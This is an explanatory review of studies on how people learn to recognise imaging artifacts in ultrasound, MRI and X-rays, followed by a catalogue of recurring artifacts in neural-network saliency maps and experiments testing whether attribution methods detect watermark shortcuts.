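In *Investigation Study of Ultrasound Practitioners’ Awareness about Artefacts of Hepatobiliary Imaging* (2022), Alsaedi, Krsoom and colleagues surveyed 94 ultrasound staff at government hospitals in Medina, Saudi Arabia. The staff judged whether images of the liver and gallbladder region showed an artifact or disease, and tried to name the artifact. There was one image for each of six artifacts.

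| Artifact | Typical appearance | Called it an artifact | Called it pathology | Named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic shadowing | Dark stripe behind a stone or bone | 85% | 15% | 68% |
| Ring-down | Bright streak below gas bubbles | 73% | 27% | 19% |
| Acoustic enhancement | Bright area behind fluid | 71% | 29% | 53% |
| Side lobe | False debris in the gallbladder | 69% | 31% | 19% |
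| Reverberation | Evenly spaced parallel lines | 54% | 46% | 18% |
| Mirror image | Copy of a structure behind a reflector | 53% | 47% | 40% |

For the mirror image and reverberation, people's choices between "artifact" and "pathology" were statistically no different from guessing. Both artifacts can lead to a wrong diagnosis, as the newborn's supposed bleed and the false echoes across the injured kidney showed.

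The table also shows that people can suspect an artifact without identifying it. Nearly three-quarters realised that the ring-down streak was an artifact, but only 19 per cent named it. Some of the others confused it with shadowing or enhancement. A practitioner who suspects an artifact but can't name it may avoid a false diagnosis, but won't know which check would confirm the suspicion.

These percentages are unreliable estimates of how often practitioners misread each artifact. There was only one image per artifact, so a difficult image could make the whole type look difficult. Most participants (72 of 94) were technologists, and more than half had under three years' experience. Radiologists and more experienced staff did better on the mirror-image artifact, but neither group did significantly better on reverberation. Participants saw only still images, so they could not tilt the probe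 or press on the tissue as they would with a patient.

Another weakness is that all six results concern artifacts. A participant who answered "artifact" every time would have scored perfectly on the first judgement, but in a clinic the same habit would lead to missed disease. Alsaedi and colleagues conclude that practitioners are highly knowledgeable about telling artifacts from pathology. The shadowing results offer some support for this, but the mirror image and reverberation results do not, and the survey did not measure how often people dismiss real disease as an artifact.

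### A trial of artifact teaching

Alsharif, Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of the educational effectiveness of a mobile learning app*, tested whether teaching helps. They recruited 35 radiographers who ran MRI scanners in 16 Saudi hospitals and showed them 25 images. Seven contained artifacts, 13 had other faults, such as too much noise or poor contrast, and five had no fault. The radiographers had to name any fault, suggest a correction and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

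Thirty-five participants judged 25 images. Nineteen of them then used a phone app for three months, while the other 16 did not have it. The app explained the physics behind image faults, showed what they look like, described remedies and included a quiz with images. Afterwards, both groups judged the same 25 images again.

In the first test, the app group gave 59 wrong answers on the artifact images. They corrected 37 of these in the second test, while the group without the app corrected 4 of its 61. A few answers changed from right to wrong, and the totals below take this into account.

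| | With the app | Without the app |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts named correctly, before | 74 of 133 (56%) | 51 of 112 (46%) |
| Artifacts named correctly, after | 108 of 133 (81%) | 51 of 112 (46%) |
| All images judged correctly, before | 288 of 475 (61%) | 241 of 400 (60%) |
| All images judged correctly, after | 402 of 475 (85%) | 235 of 400 (59%) |
| Median confidence in naming, before | 90 | 90 |
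| Median confidence in naming, after | 85 | 90 |

The app group also became better at choosing remedies. On the images where the remedy concerned an artifact, its correct answers rose from 27 to 45 out of 57, while the other group's went from 24 to 23 out of 48.

The app group's median confidence fell slightly even as its accuracy rose, though the change in confidence did not differ significantly from that in the other group. This may be a good result. If a rating of 90 means a 90 per cent chance of being right, both groups were far too confident at the start, when they judged about 60 per cent of the images correctly. By the end, the app group's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the other group was as overconfident as before. With so few people, the match could be a coincidence, but the trial suggests that teaching can improve recognition without making people more confident.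 It also shows that people can be very confident and still recognise artifacts poorly, which matters if a department relies on staff to ask for help when they are unsure.

The trial's main weakness is that it used the same images before and after. The group without the app did not improve, so just seeing the images twice does not explain the gain. But the app users had three months to look up patterns they remembered from the first test. They may have learned the answers for those seven images without becoming much better at recognising the same artifacts in new ones.

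The task was also easier than clinical work in that the radiographers knew they were looking for faults, and 20 of the 25 images had one. They did not have to decide whether a dark rim was a ringing artifact or a patch of heart muscle with poor blood supply, so the trial did not test whether they could tell an artifact from a real feature that looks like it.

### Learning from examples with feedback

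People can often tell two kinds of image apart without being able to explain how. Most adults can recognise a face as male or female, but few could list the distances and contrasts they rely on. **Perceptual training** develops this kind of skill. Learners get few or no explicit rules. They classify many images and find out immediately after each one whether they were right. Ordinary radiology training relies more on rules, and trainees see cases as they come in, often with late feedback or none.

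Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, tested perceptual training on 139 novices (142 elsewhere in the paper), most of them university students. They looked at X-rays of a hip and pressed a key to indicate whether it was broken. After a mistake, the computer showed the image again, with arrows at the fracture if there was one. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture, so the feedback was reliable. The novices then took a test on new images without feedback.

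In the first two of six experiments, the novices also took a test before training and were right 55.9 per cent of the time, a little better than guessing. Later experiments offered more practice and had no first test. From the results of groups trained on 640 and 1,280 images, Chen and colleagues estimated that the five best novices in a group would, on average, match five certified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes of training. They chose these novices by their scores on the first half of the final test and assessed them on the second half. The average novice did not reach even the level of junior residents after 1,280 images, although the gap was small.

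One group practised only on the harder X-rays, which earlier novices had classified correctly between 5 and 75 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues expected this to speed up learning, as it often does for artificial neural networks. Instead, the group did worse on the final test than people who had practised on a random selection, despite having more practice trials. This is more likely to be because the hard cases gave a distorted idea of what hips usually look like than because the images were repeated. The hard set contained only 62 images, each shown four times, but in another comparison, novices who saw 320 images twice did as well as those who saw 640 different ones.

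A collection of striking artifacts could distort expectations in the same way. Chen and colleagues recommend that each kind of image appear in training about as often as it would in practice, but they did not follow this advice. Half of the images in both their training and their tests showed a fracture, so their results do not show how the novices would perform where fractures are rare.

### Where examples are not enough

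Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, trained ninety novices to grade the amount of fat in a liver from 1 to 7 on ultrasound images. This is harder than detecting a hip fracture, which is a yes-or-no decision about one part of an image. The correct answer for each case was the average of five experts' grades. The novices read a short introduction with one annotated image and four examples, then graded 400 cases with feedback over four sessions. This took about an hour in total.

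The novices' average distance from the correct grade fell by about 0.7 of a grade, a large effect (1.44 standard deviations), and most of the improvement came in the first session. They were still about 0.45 of a grade further from the correct answer than the experts, whose average error was 0.75. The test may have overstated the novices' skill, because Marris and colleagues had removed 119 of the 505 cases, those in which at least one expert differed from the average by more than one grade.

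Since practice alone had not closed the gap, Marris and colleagues tested whether teaching rules would help. The experts named three features they looked for: the brightness of the liver tissue, the bright lines around its blood vessels, and the difference in brightness between upper and lower tissue. The researchers then divided 200 new participants into four groups. One trained as before, one saw arrows, circles and short descriptions of the features after each answer, one learned the features one at a time, and one did both. All four groups improved by about the same amount, so the study detected no added benefit from the annotations or from learning the features one at a time.

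Rules may still help despite this result. Every group had read the short introduction, so the experiment compared more rules with fewer. The three features may also have been poor rules, since each is a matter of degree and may be informative only in combination with the others. Marris and colleagues cite two earlier studies, on appendicitis and on breast lesions, in which there was one place to look and marking it helped. Some artifacts, such as the copy behind a reflector, also appear in one place, while others affect the whole picture.

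When questioned further, the experts said they also reasoned about how the machine had made the image. For example, an expert might first notice from the blood vessels that the gain, which sets how strongly the machine amplifies echoes, was too high. Because this changes what brightness means in the image, the expert would then rely on other features. The novices lacked this knowledge, which may explain why they fell short, but they also had only an hour of practice, and experts do not always describe their own reasoning accurately.

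Readers need similar reasoning to recognise the artifacts in the catalogue. A reader who has seen hundreds of labelled examples may learn to suspect a dark rim in a heart scan, but examples alone will not teach them that halving the pixel size should halve the rim's width. It seems sensible to use examples with feedback to teach people to notice a suspicious pattern, and explanations of the imaging process to teach them how to check it. No study has tested this combination for artifacts. Chen and colleagues and Marris and colleagues trained people to recognise disease, and neither team asked participants to distinguish an artifact from its mimic. Chen and colleagues also excluded X-rays with metal implants.

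Teaching people where to look has had mixed results. Many teachers tell students to inspect the parts of a chest X-ray in a fixed order. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, review an experiment in which students trained this way examined more of each image but interpreted it no better. They also describe a study in which physician assistants who learned specific eye movements found more lung nodules. Like the perceptual training studies, this research concerns disease rather than artifacts.

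### From practice images to new ones

In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) measured how much learning carries over to new images. Over four days, 60 novices practised on pairs of chest X-rays, choosing the one with a tumour and then clicking on the tumour. The computer gave feedback on both answers. In separate tests, the novices judged single X-rays, some from the practice set and some new.

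Sha and colleagues scored the tests with $d'$, which measures how well a person separates two kinds of image:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of tumour images the person calls abnormal, $F$ is the share of normal images the person calls abnormal, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who cannot tell the images apart has a $d'$ of 0. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to about 69 per cent correct if half the images show a tumour and the person favours neither answer. Always choosing the same answer earns no credit under this measure, unlike in the first judgement in the Medina survey.

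The clearest results come from an experiment with 24 people in which none of the new images appeared twice. Their scores were close to 0 before training. Afterwards they reached 1.14 on the practice images and 0.74 on new ones, or roughly 72 and 64 per cent correct. The skill carried over to new images, but a test that used only familiar images would have exaggerated it. The MRI app trial has this problem, although its radiographers did not practise on the test images with feedback, so familiarity may have helped them less.

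In another test, Sha and colleagues cut the tumour out of the X-rays and showed novices only the rest. The novices could often tell which practice images had contained a tumour, but they could not do this with new images. Some of their extra learning apparently consisted of incidental details, such as a slightly darker rib cage, which resemble the shortcuts that neural networks use.

After four days of practice, the novices looked at complete new images and correctly answered "cancer" 66 per cent of the time for the most obvious tumours, but only 41 per cent of the time for the faintest. They also answered "cancer" for 41 per cent of healthy lungs, so the training had given them no measurable ability to detect the faintest tumours. A course on artifacts could likewise teach learners to recognise clear examples but not the faint ones that are easiest to confuse with disease.

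Skill is even less likely to transfer to a different task. Chen and colleagues expect only part of their novices' skill to carry over to fractures in other bones. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in the crowded pictures of the children's books. In another, radiologists' experience made no difference when they searched for hospitals on maps. Skill in reading medical images seems to depend heavily on the kind of image, so there is little reason to expect someone good at spotting ultrasound artifacts to be good at spotting those in saliency maps without separate training.

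### Retention and effects on patients

None of these training studies shows how long the skill lasts. Chen's and Marris's teams tested their novices at the end of training, Sha's team gave the final test on the last day of practice, and the radiographers in the app trial took the second test at the end of their three months with the app.

*Is ultrasound training sustainable?*, a systematic review of ultrasound teaching, provides the nearest evidence on retention. It includes a randomised trial in which 77 emergency medical technician students learned to recognise B-lines, bright vertical streaks below the lung surface. B-lines are an artifact that doctors use as a sign of fluid in the lung. In a course of about 20 minutes, one group learned from videos of real B-lines and the other from simulated ones. By the follow-up, scores had dropped by 14 per cent in the first group and 15.2 per cent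 in the second. However, the students learned to use an artifact as a sign of disease, which is different from learning not to mistake an artifact for disease.

There appears to be no controlled trial of artifact teaching more recent than the MRI app study. Newer studies of radiology education cover other subjects or measure something else. For example, *Academic‐Year Differences in Dental Students' Knowledge of Non‐Ionising Imaging*, a 2026 survey that did not evaluate any teaching, found that dental students scored on average 6.95 out of 16 on questions about MRI artifacts, with no significant difference between academic years.

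*A multicentre immersive virtual-world course for radiology residents* (2026) reports that test scores on reading X-rays rose from 60.4 to 70.2 per cent among 47 residents. The study compared scores only before and after the course. *What works in radiology education for medical students*, a 2024 meta-analysis, reports that such designs are common in this field and usually produce large effects. They cannot show whether a new course works better than existing teaching. The MRI app trial's result was informative because the group without the app did not improve on a second attempt at the same images.

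No study seems to have examined whether teaching people about artifacts reduces wrong diagnoses, unnecessary scans or mistaken operations. The case of the patient whose heart surgery was cancelled after a second examination shows that a false flap can put someone at risk, but a single case is not enough to establish that a course would prevent such errors.

General error rates also reveal little about how well radiologists learn to recognise artifacts. Waite and colleagues put the error rate for images that contain an abnormality at about 33 per cent and report that it has not improved in seven decades. Most of these errors are missed findings, whereas mistaking an artifact for disease usually causes a false alarm. Better recognition of artifacts could therefore prevent many false alarms and leave the 33 per cent almost unchanged, so the lack of improvement does not show that teaching about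 artifacts has failed.

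## Known artifacts in saliency maps

Several recurring patterns in saliency maps come from the attribution method, the network's architecture or the software that draws the map. They fit the same five-part form as scanner artifacts.

| Pattern | Appearance | Failed assumption | Mimic | Action that tells them apart | Remedy and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn edges | Crisp outlines of objects | Bright pixels mattered for the class in question | A network that recognises the object's shape | Request the map for another class | Plain gradient, which is noisier |
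| Grid | Dots or checks at regular intervals | All pixels enter the calculation in the same way | A network that relies on fine texture | Shift the picture by one pixel | Smoothing, which may hide real differences |
| Baseline blanks | Areas of one colour stay dark | The baseline colour carries no information | A network that ignores those areas | Change the baseline colour | Many baselines, which take longer and may add false background |
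| Enlarged blobs | Smooth, rounded patches | The map is as detailed as the picture | A network that uses exactly the area under the patch | View the map before enlargement | Maps from earlier layers, which are noisier |
| Padding frame | A dim or bright band along the border | The network treats border pixels like any others | A network that ignores the margin or relies on a marker there | Add a margin to the picture | Different padding, which requires retraining |
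| Separate scaling | Every map has equally bright peaks | The same colour means the same score | Strong evidence in every picture | Print the range of scores | One scale for all maps, which makes weak maps look empty |

### Outlines that follow edges in the input

Some attribution methods produce maps that look like a clean drawing of the object. Two of them, Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, are variants of the plain gradient. A computer calculates a gradient by working backwards from the class score, layer by layer. At each ReLU, the plain gradient passes a slope back only if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the picture. Deconvolution passes the slope back only if the slope itself is positive, and guided backpropagation does so only if both the input and the slope are positive.

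Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why discarding negative slopes gives such clean maps. Take a network with random weights and a small patch $p$ of the picture. Each filter $w_i$ responds to the patch with $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot p)$, and the class score adds up these responses with weights $V_i$. Apart from a scaling factor, the map for the patch is

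$$s=\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot p>0}h(V_i)\,w_i$$

where $h(V_i)$ is $V_i$ for the plain gradient and $\max(V_i,0)$ for guided backpropagation. The sum includes only filters that respond to the patch, and the average of these filters looks like the patch. In the plain gradient, about half of the weights $V_i$ are negative, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation replaces the negative weights with zero. Nothing cancels, and the sum approximates the patch. Across the whole picture, the method redraws the input for any class, even though the network has learned nothing.

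Training makes the pattern more deceptive because the early filters of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so the redrawn picture loses its plain background and keeps the outlines. Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 images and compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The plain-gradient maps differed far more than those from guided backpropagation and Deconvolution. When the team altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the plain-gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

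A reader can request the map for a different class. If the outline stays the same, it is no evidence of why the network chose the original class. But two classes may actually depend on the same pixels, so it also helps to run a randomisation test, which repeats the explanation on a network with random weights. Switching to the plain gradient removes the redrawing but makes the map much harder to read.

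A saliency map that outlines an object can look right even when the network ignores the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this with pictures of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct digit. A network trained on these pictures was over 99 per cent accurate, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector with some blurring, which uses no information from the network, highlighted the digit and so looked like a better explanation than a real attribution map, which highlighted the corner.

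### Grids from strided layers

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps as they go, often by moving a filter two pixels at a time instead of one. The step size is the stride. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of 2, the windows along a row cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on. Away from the border, two windows cover each even-numbered pixel and only one covers each odd-numbered pixel. If all the weights, and all the slopes from the layer above, equal 1, the gradient in two dimensions is

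$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\\4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the pattern repeats across the picture, whatever the picture contains.

A saliency map can show a grid even when the filter's windows cover every pixel equally. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter two pixels wide with a stride of 2, so that exactly one window covers each pixel. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the bottom right one is −1. On a 16 by 16 picture of identical pixels, the bottom right pixel of every two-by-two block has a gradient of −1 and the others have 1, because each position in a block is always multiplied by the same weight. In a more extreme case, described in *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), a filter one pixel wide with a stride of 2 skips three-quarters of its input, so those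 positions receive no gradient through that layer. ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used classifiers, both contain such layers.

Max-pooling, another way to shrink a feature map, keeps only the largest value in each window. When the gradient is computed back through the network, only the position that held that value receives any of it. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear checkerboard in the gradients after max-pooling and a weaker one after average-pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window. Fine-grained patterns also increased at the max-pooling layers of an untrained ResNet50, so they came from the architecture rather than from training.

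Shifting the picture by one pixel helps to identify a grid artifact in the map. Texture from the picture moves with it, while the grid stays fixed relative to the frame. Max-pooling complicates this check because the position of the maximum within each window depends on the picture, although the windows do not move.

Remedies either smooth the gradient or change the network. Muzellec and colleagues filter out the finest patterns. To test the result, they remove pixels from a picture and add them to a blank one in order of saliency, and measure how quickly the network's prediction responds. On a ResNet50, the filter raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.24 to 0.31. The filter added little computing time once tuned, but each combination of network and method needed its own setting. They chose each setting to maximise the same measure on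 1,280 images, then tested it on other images. A second measure of faithfulness barely changed, and the filter helped less on vision transformers.

Herdt and colleagues tried three remedies on maps computed inside the network:

| Remedy | Effect on ResNet34's accuracy | Change in deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the gradient over four small shifts | None | 16.2% worse |
| Train smoother replacement layers | 73.29% to 73.12% | 11.8% worse |
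| Average the layer's output over four small shifts | 73.29% to 53.25% | 44.2% worse |

The deletion score measures how well a map identifies pixels whose removal lowers the class score. The changes in deletion score are averages over three networks. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the smoother maps may do worse because some pixels have more influence in the original network. A grid in a plain gradient may therefore accurately reflect the network's sensitivity, but readers are mistaken if they attribute it to the content of the picture.

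### Blank areas at the baseline colour

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope along the path by $(x_i-x'_i)$, the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel on a black baseline gets zero credit, however much the network depends on it. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and two pixels have the same average slope of 0.5, then with a black baseline a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets a credit of 0.45, and one of brightness 0.02 gets 0.01.

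*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a map of a killer whale in which the black parts are missing. In a medical image, the missing part can be the most important one. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because dark lesions would receive almost no importance, even though black is strongly associated with melanoma. The problem also affects methods other than Integrated Gradients. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a baseline of zero is implicit in Gradient × Input and in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward through the network.

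For many networks, a baseline of zero is grey rather than black, because the software subtracts an average colour from each picture before the network receives it. Herdt and colleagues used such a baseline for their ImageNet networks. A reader who doesn't know that the baseline is grey may look for missing black areas when the grey ones are missing.

Changing the baseline can show whether its colour caused a blank area in the saliency map. With a white baseline, black areas can receive credit, but white areas cannot. If a dark area stays blank with both a black and a white baseline, the baseline colour does not explain the gap. The total credit may also change, because completeness requires it to equal the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

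The blank area is correct, because the method explains how the picture's score differs from the baseline's. The error is in assuming that black means "nothing here". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares this with a patient whose blood sugar is recorded as zero. That value would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would receive no credit for the network's prediction of high risk.

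Every replacement baseline has drawbacks. A blurred copy of the picture favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred. Random noise leaves pixels blank in the saliency map wherever the noise happens to match the picture. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that neither noise nor a black image resembles anything in the training data.

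Expected gradients averages over many training images as baselines instead of using a fixed blank colour, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) explains. It needs access to such images and more samples before the result settles. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. A black baseline can give cleaner pictures of edges, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, and this may explain its popularity.

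### Smooth blobs from a coarse map

In many networks, a Grad-CAM map has 7 by 7 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the picture by interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. If a single cell has the value 1 and its neighbours 0, interpolation produces a smooth peak that reaches zero only at the neighbouring centres. The base of this peak is 64 pixels wide and covers about 8 per cent of the picture, four times the area of the cell.

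*Augmented Grad-CAM* (2020) calls the poor localisation from such enlargement inevitable. Readers may still treat the edge of a blob as the edge of the region the network used. In a chest X-ray, a blob that ends neatly at the heart could have the same outline if the heart were 10 pixels further left.

Displaying the 49 cells as plain squares is an easy way to expose the false detail, but it does not test whether the map highlights the right squares. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight areas of a picture that the network has no access to. This can happen because Grad-CAM applies the same weight to every cell of a feature map. If a filter responds to fur in two places and later layers use only one of those responses, the map can still highlight both places.

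Producing a finer map requires a change of method. *Augmented Grad-CAM* combines maps from several altered copies of the picture, which means running the network several times. Herdt and colleagues instead apply gradient methods to earlier layers, which have more cells. On ResNet50, the best of these maps had a deletion score of 0.044, against 0.147 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). But they also found the grids in gradients from earlier layers, so a reader who switches methods to avoid coarse maps needs to be able to recognise grids.

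### Frames from padding

Most networks add a ring of zeros around a picture, a step called padding, so that a filter three pixels wide can be centred on the outermost pixels. With a stride of 1, the filter covers each inner pixel in a row from three positions, but the outermost pixels from only two. In two dimensions, a 3×3 filter covers an inner pixel from nine positions, a pixel on the side from six and a corner pixel from four.

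The effect spreads inwards with each added layer. After two such layers, an inner pixel in a row can influence the output along nine routes, the second pixel from the edge along eight, and the outermost pixel along five. If all routes carried equal weight, the gradient would be about 56 per cent of its normal strength at the border and about 31 per cent at a corner. This gives the map a dim frame, which looks as though the network does not use the margin.

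Padding with zeros can also produce a bright frame in a heat map. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 detects changes in brightness along a row. On a uniform picture of brightness 1, it gives 0 in the interior. At the left border, it covers a padding zero followed by two ones and gives 1, because it detects the edge between the padding and the picture. A heat map built from the filter's responses may light up there. On an X-ray, this band could be mistaken for evidence that the network relies on a hospital's marker near the border, a shortcut that networks are known to use.

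The strength of either frame depends on the trained weights, so counting predicts where a frame will appear but not how strong it will be. A reader can check a suspicious band by extending the picture by, say, 32 pixels of similar background without rescaling it. A band caused by padding moves out to the new border, while a response to a marker stays with the marker. If the network accepts only one picture size, shifting the picture inwards and cropping the far side has a similar effect.

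Switching gradient methods does not remove the frame, because they all pass gradients back through the same padded layers. Padding with a mirror image of the border avoids the sharp step to zero, but it changes the inputs to later layers, so the network needs retraining. Cropping the border from the map takes less work, but it would hide any real marker there.

### False contrast from separate scaling

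Most software divides each saliency map by its own largest score before it assigns colours. A map with a peak of 0.002 then looks as intense as one with a peak of 2. Someone who compares the maps for a confident decision and a doubtful one sees two bright spots and may conclude that the network had equally strong evidence for both.

Other display choices discard more information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* follows a common practice of taking absolute values and capping scores at the 99th percentile. Taking absolute values makes a pixel that counts against the class look the same as one that counts for it. The cap gives about 500 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture the same brightest shade, even if one has a hundred times the score of another, but it also prevents a few extreme pixels from leaving the rest of the map black.

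Printing the range of scores beside the map makes the problem easy to see. A shared scale for all maps corrects it without a change of attribution method, though weak maps then look empty. This helps only if scores from different pictures are comparable, and Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, doubt that they always are. They used artificial datasets built from logical rules, in which some inputs were irrelevant to the answer. Many methods gave these inputs scores above zero, and sometimes the scores varied strongly. A faint glow may therefore mean nothing, and equal scores in two pictures may not indicate equal importance.

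### A true map that readers misread

Even a faithful map without any of these patterns can mislead. Suppose a network must estimate $y$ from two inputs:

$$x_1=y+s,\qquad x_2=s,\qquad f=x_1-x_2=y$$

Here $s$ is a disturbance unrelated to $y$. For instance, $x_1$ could be the brightness of a suspicious spot in a scan and $x_2$ the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the exposure. The network subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ and gets the right answer.

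The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a map of absolute values marks both equally, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about $y$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a **suppressor**, because the model uses it to remove a disturbance from another input. When $y=1$ and $s=3$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $x_1$ a credit of 4 and $x_2$ a credit of −3. If $s$ is 10 instead, the credits are 11 and −10, although $y$ and the output have not changed.

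The map correctly shows that the network uses $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from $y$ to $y+s$, which is usually wrong. A reader errs only by concluding that the corner of the scan reveals something about the disease, or that the network has learned a shortcut. Trying to fix the network by removing the corner from its input would make it worse.

A marked suppressor differs from guided backpropagation on a random network, where the picture misrepresents the computation. A better attribution method can correct a false picture, but it should still mark a suppressor. Blacking out part of the input can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, since the output changes in both cases. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know whether $x_2$ on its own is associated with $y$ in the data. Many artifacts in the catalogue fall between the suppressor and guided backpropagation cases.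 A baseline blank, for example, is correct relative to the chosen baseline, but that isn't the comparison the reader intended.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a well-known success story for saliency maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) studied a network that distinguished horses from cars. They reported that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared mainly on one class, and concluded that the network used it as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not used it.

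Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a pale, translucent logo appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures in each class. The third had no logo. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random initialisations.

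The networks trained with the predictive watermark learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures like those in their training set but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the balanced version had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, which resembles expected gradients. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by that of all pixels, so 1 means no special emphasis. The table gives the average ratio for watermarked cats and dogs together, followed by the share of variation in the ratio ($R^2$) that two factors accounted for.

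| Method | Watermark predicted class | Watermark equally common | No watermark in training | $R^2$: watermark present or absent | $R^2$: predictive or equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

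Without the watermark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. A simple edge detector, which involves no network, gave the watermark a score of 1.7. The scores therefore depended far more on whether the watermark was present than on whether the network had learned to use it as a shortcut. The maps emphasised the watermark slightly more in the shortcut networks. This difference was statistically reliable but far too small for a reader to recognise in a single map. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

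The saliency maps gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained on images without one. When the comparison includes these networks, the training version accounts for up to a third of the variation ($R^2$ of 0.33, for Deconvolution). This result shows that training does affect the maps, although Clark and colleagues argue that they are largely independent of the model. The effect would mislead anyone searching for shortcuts, because the networks with the brightest watermark could not have learned to use it.

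Another experiment reversed the number code for brightness, so that 1 meant darkest instead of lightest. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. In the networks trained with watermarks, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermark area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The baseline artifact probably explains this, because the pale watermark now had values near zero, and these methods tend to assign little importance to such values. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still emphasised the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to its sharp edges.

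The second study changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the dataset, half the animal pictures were darker than normal and half the vehicle pictures were lighter. Another version had equal numbers of dark and light pictures in each class, and a third had no darkened or lightened pictures. The AUC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

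Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. Deconvolution instead gave lightness extra importance in both kinds of altered picture, but only in networks that had learned lightness as a shortcut, which is what a user would want. Yet Nie and colleagues had shown that Deconvolution redraws its input, so how a method does on one artifact is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

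### How far the watermark result reaches

One defence of saliency maps is that they measure sensitivity, and a network may be sensitive to a watermark without having learned it as a shortcut. The accuracy figures partly support this. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark and 0.85 when most dogs and few cats did. The watermark evidently disrupted these networks, so a map that highlights it may be partly right. Networks trained on the balanced version could have used the watermark as a suppressor to recover the animal beneath it. This defence does not explain why changing the number code reversed the result for three methods.

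Clark and colleagues tested only one type of small network, using each method's default settings. They did not control the information in the animals, which may have scored higher than the watermark in some pictures. They took absolute values, so they could not see whether the watermark counted towards "dog" in the shortcut networks and towards no particular class in the others. Signed maps might have separated the networks better.

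Some researchers propose tuning the settings of attribution methods until the maps match human annotations. Clark and colleagues object that such annotations are rarely available, and that a method tuned to highlight known lesions gives biased evidence about whether the network uses them. Muzellec and colleagues had earlier defended gradient methods, arguing that filtering makes them competitive with slower methods that alter the input and measure the change in output. Their filter removes fine-grained noise, but it was not designed to stop a method from favouring bright or sharply outlined objects, and they did not test whether it does.

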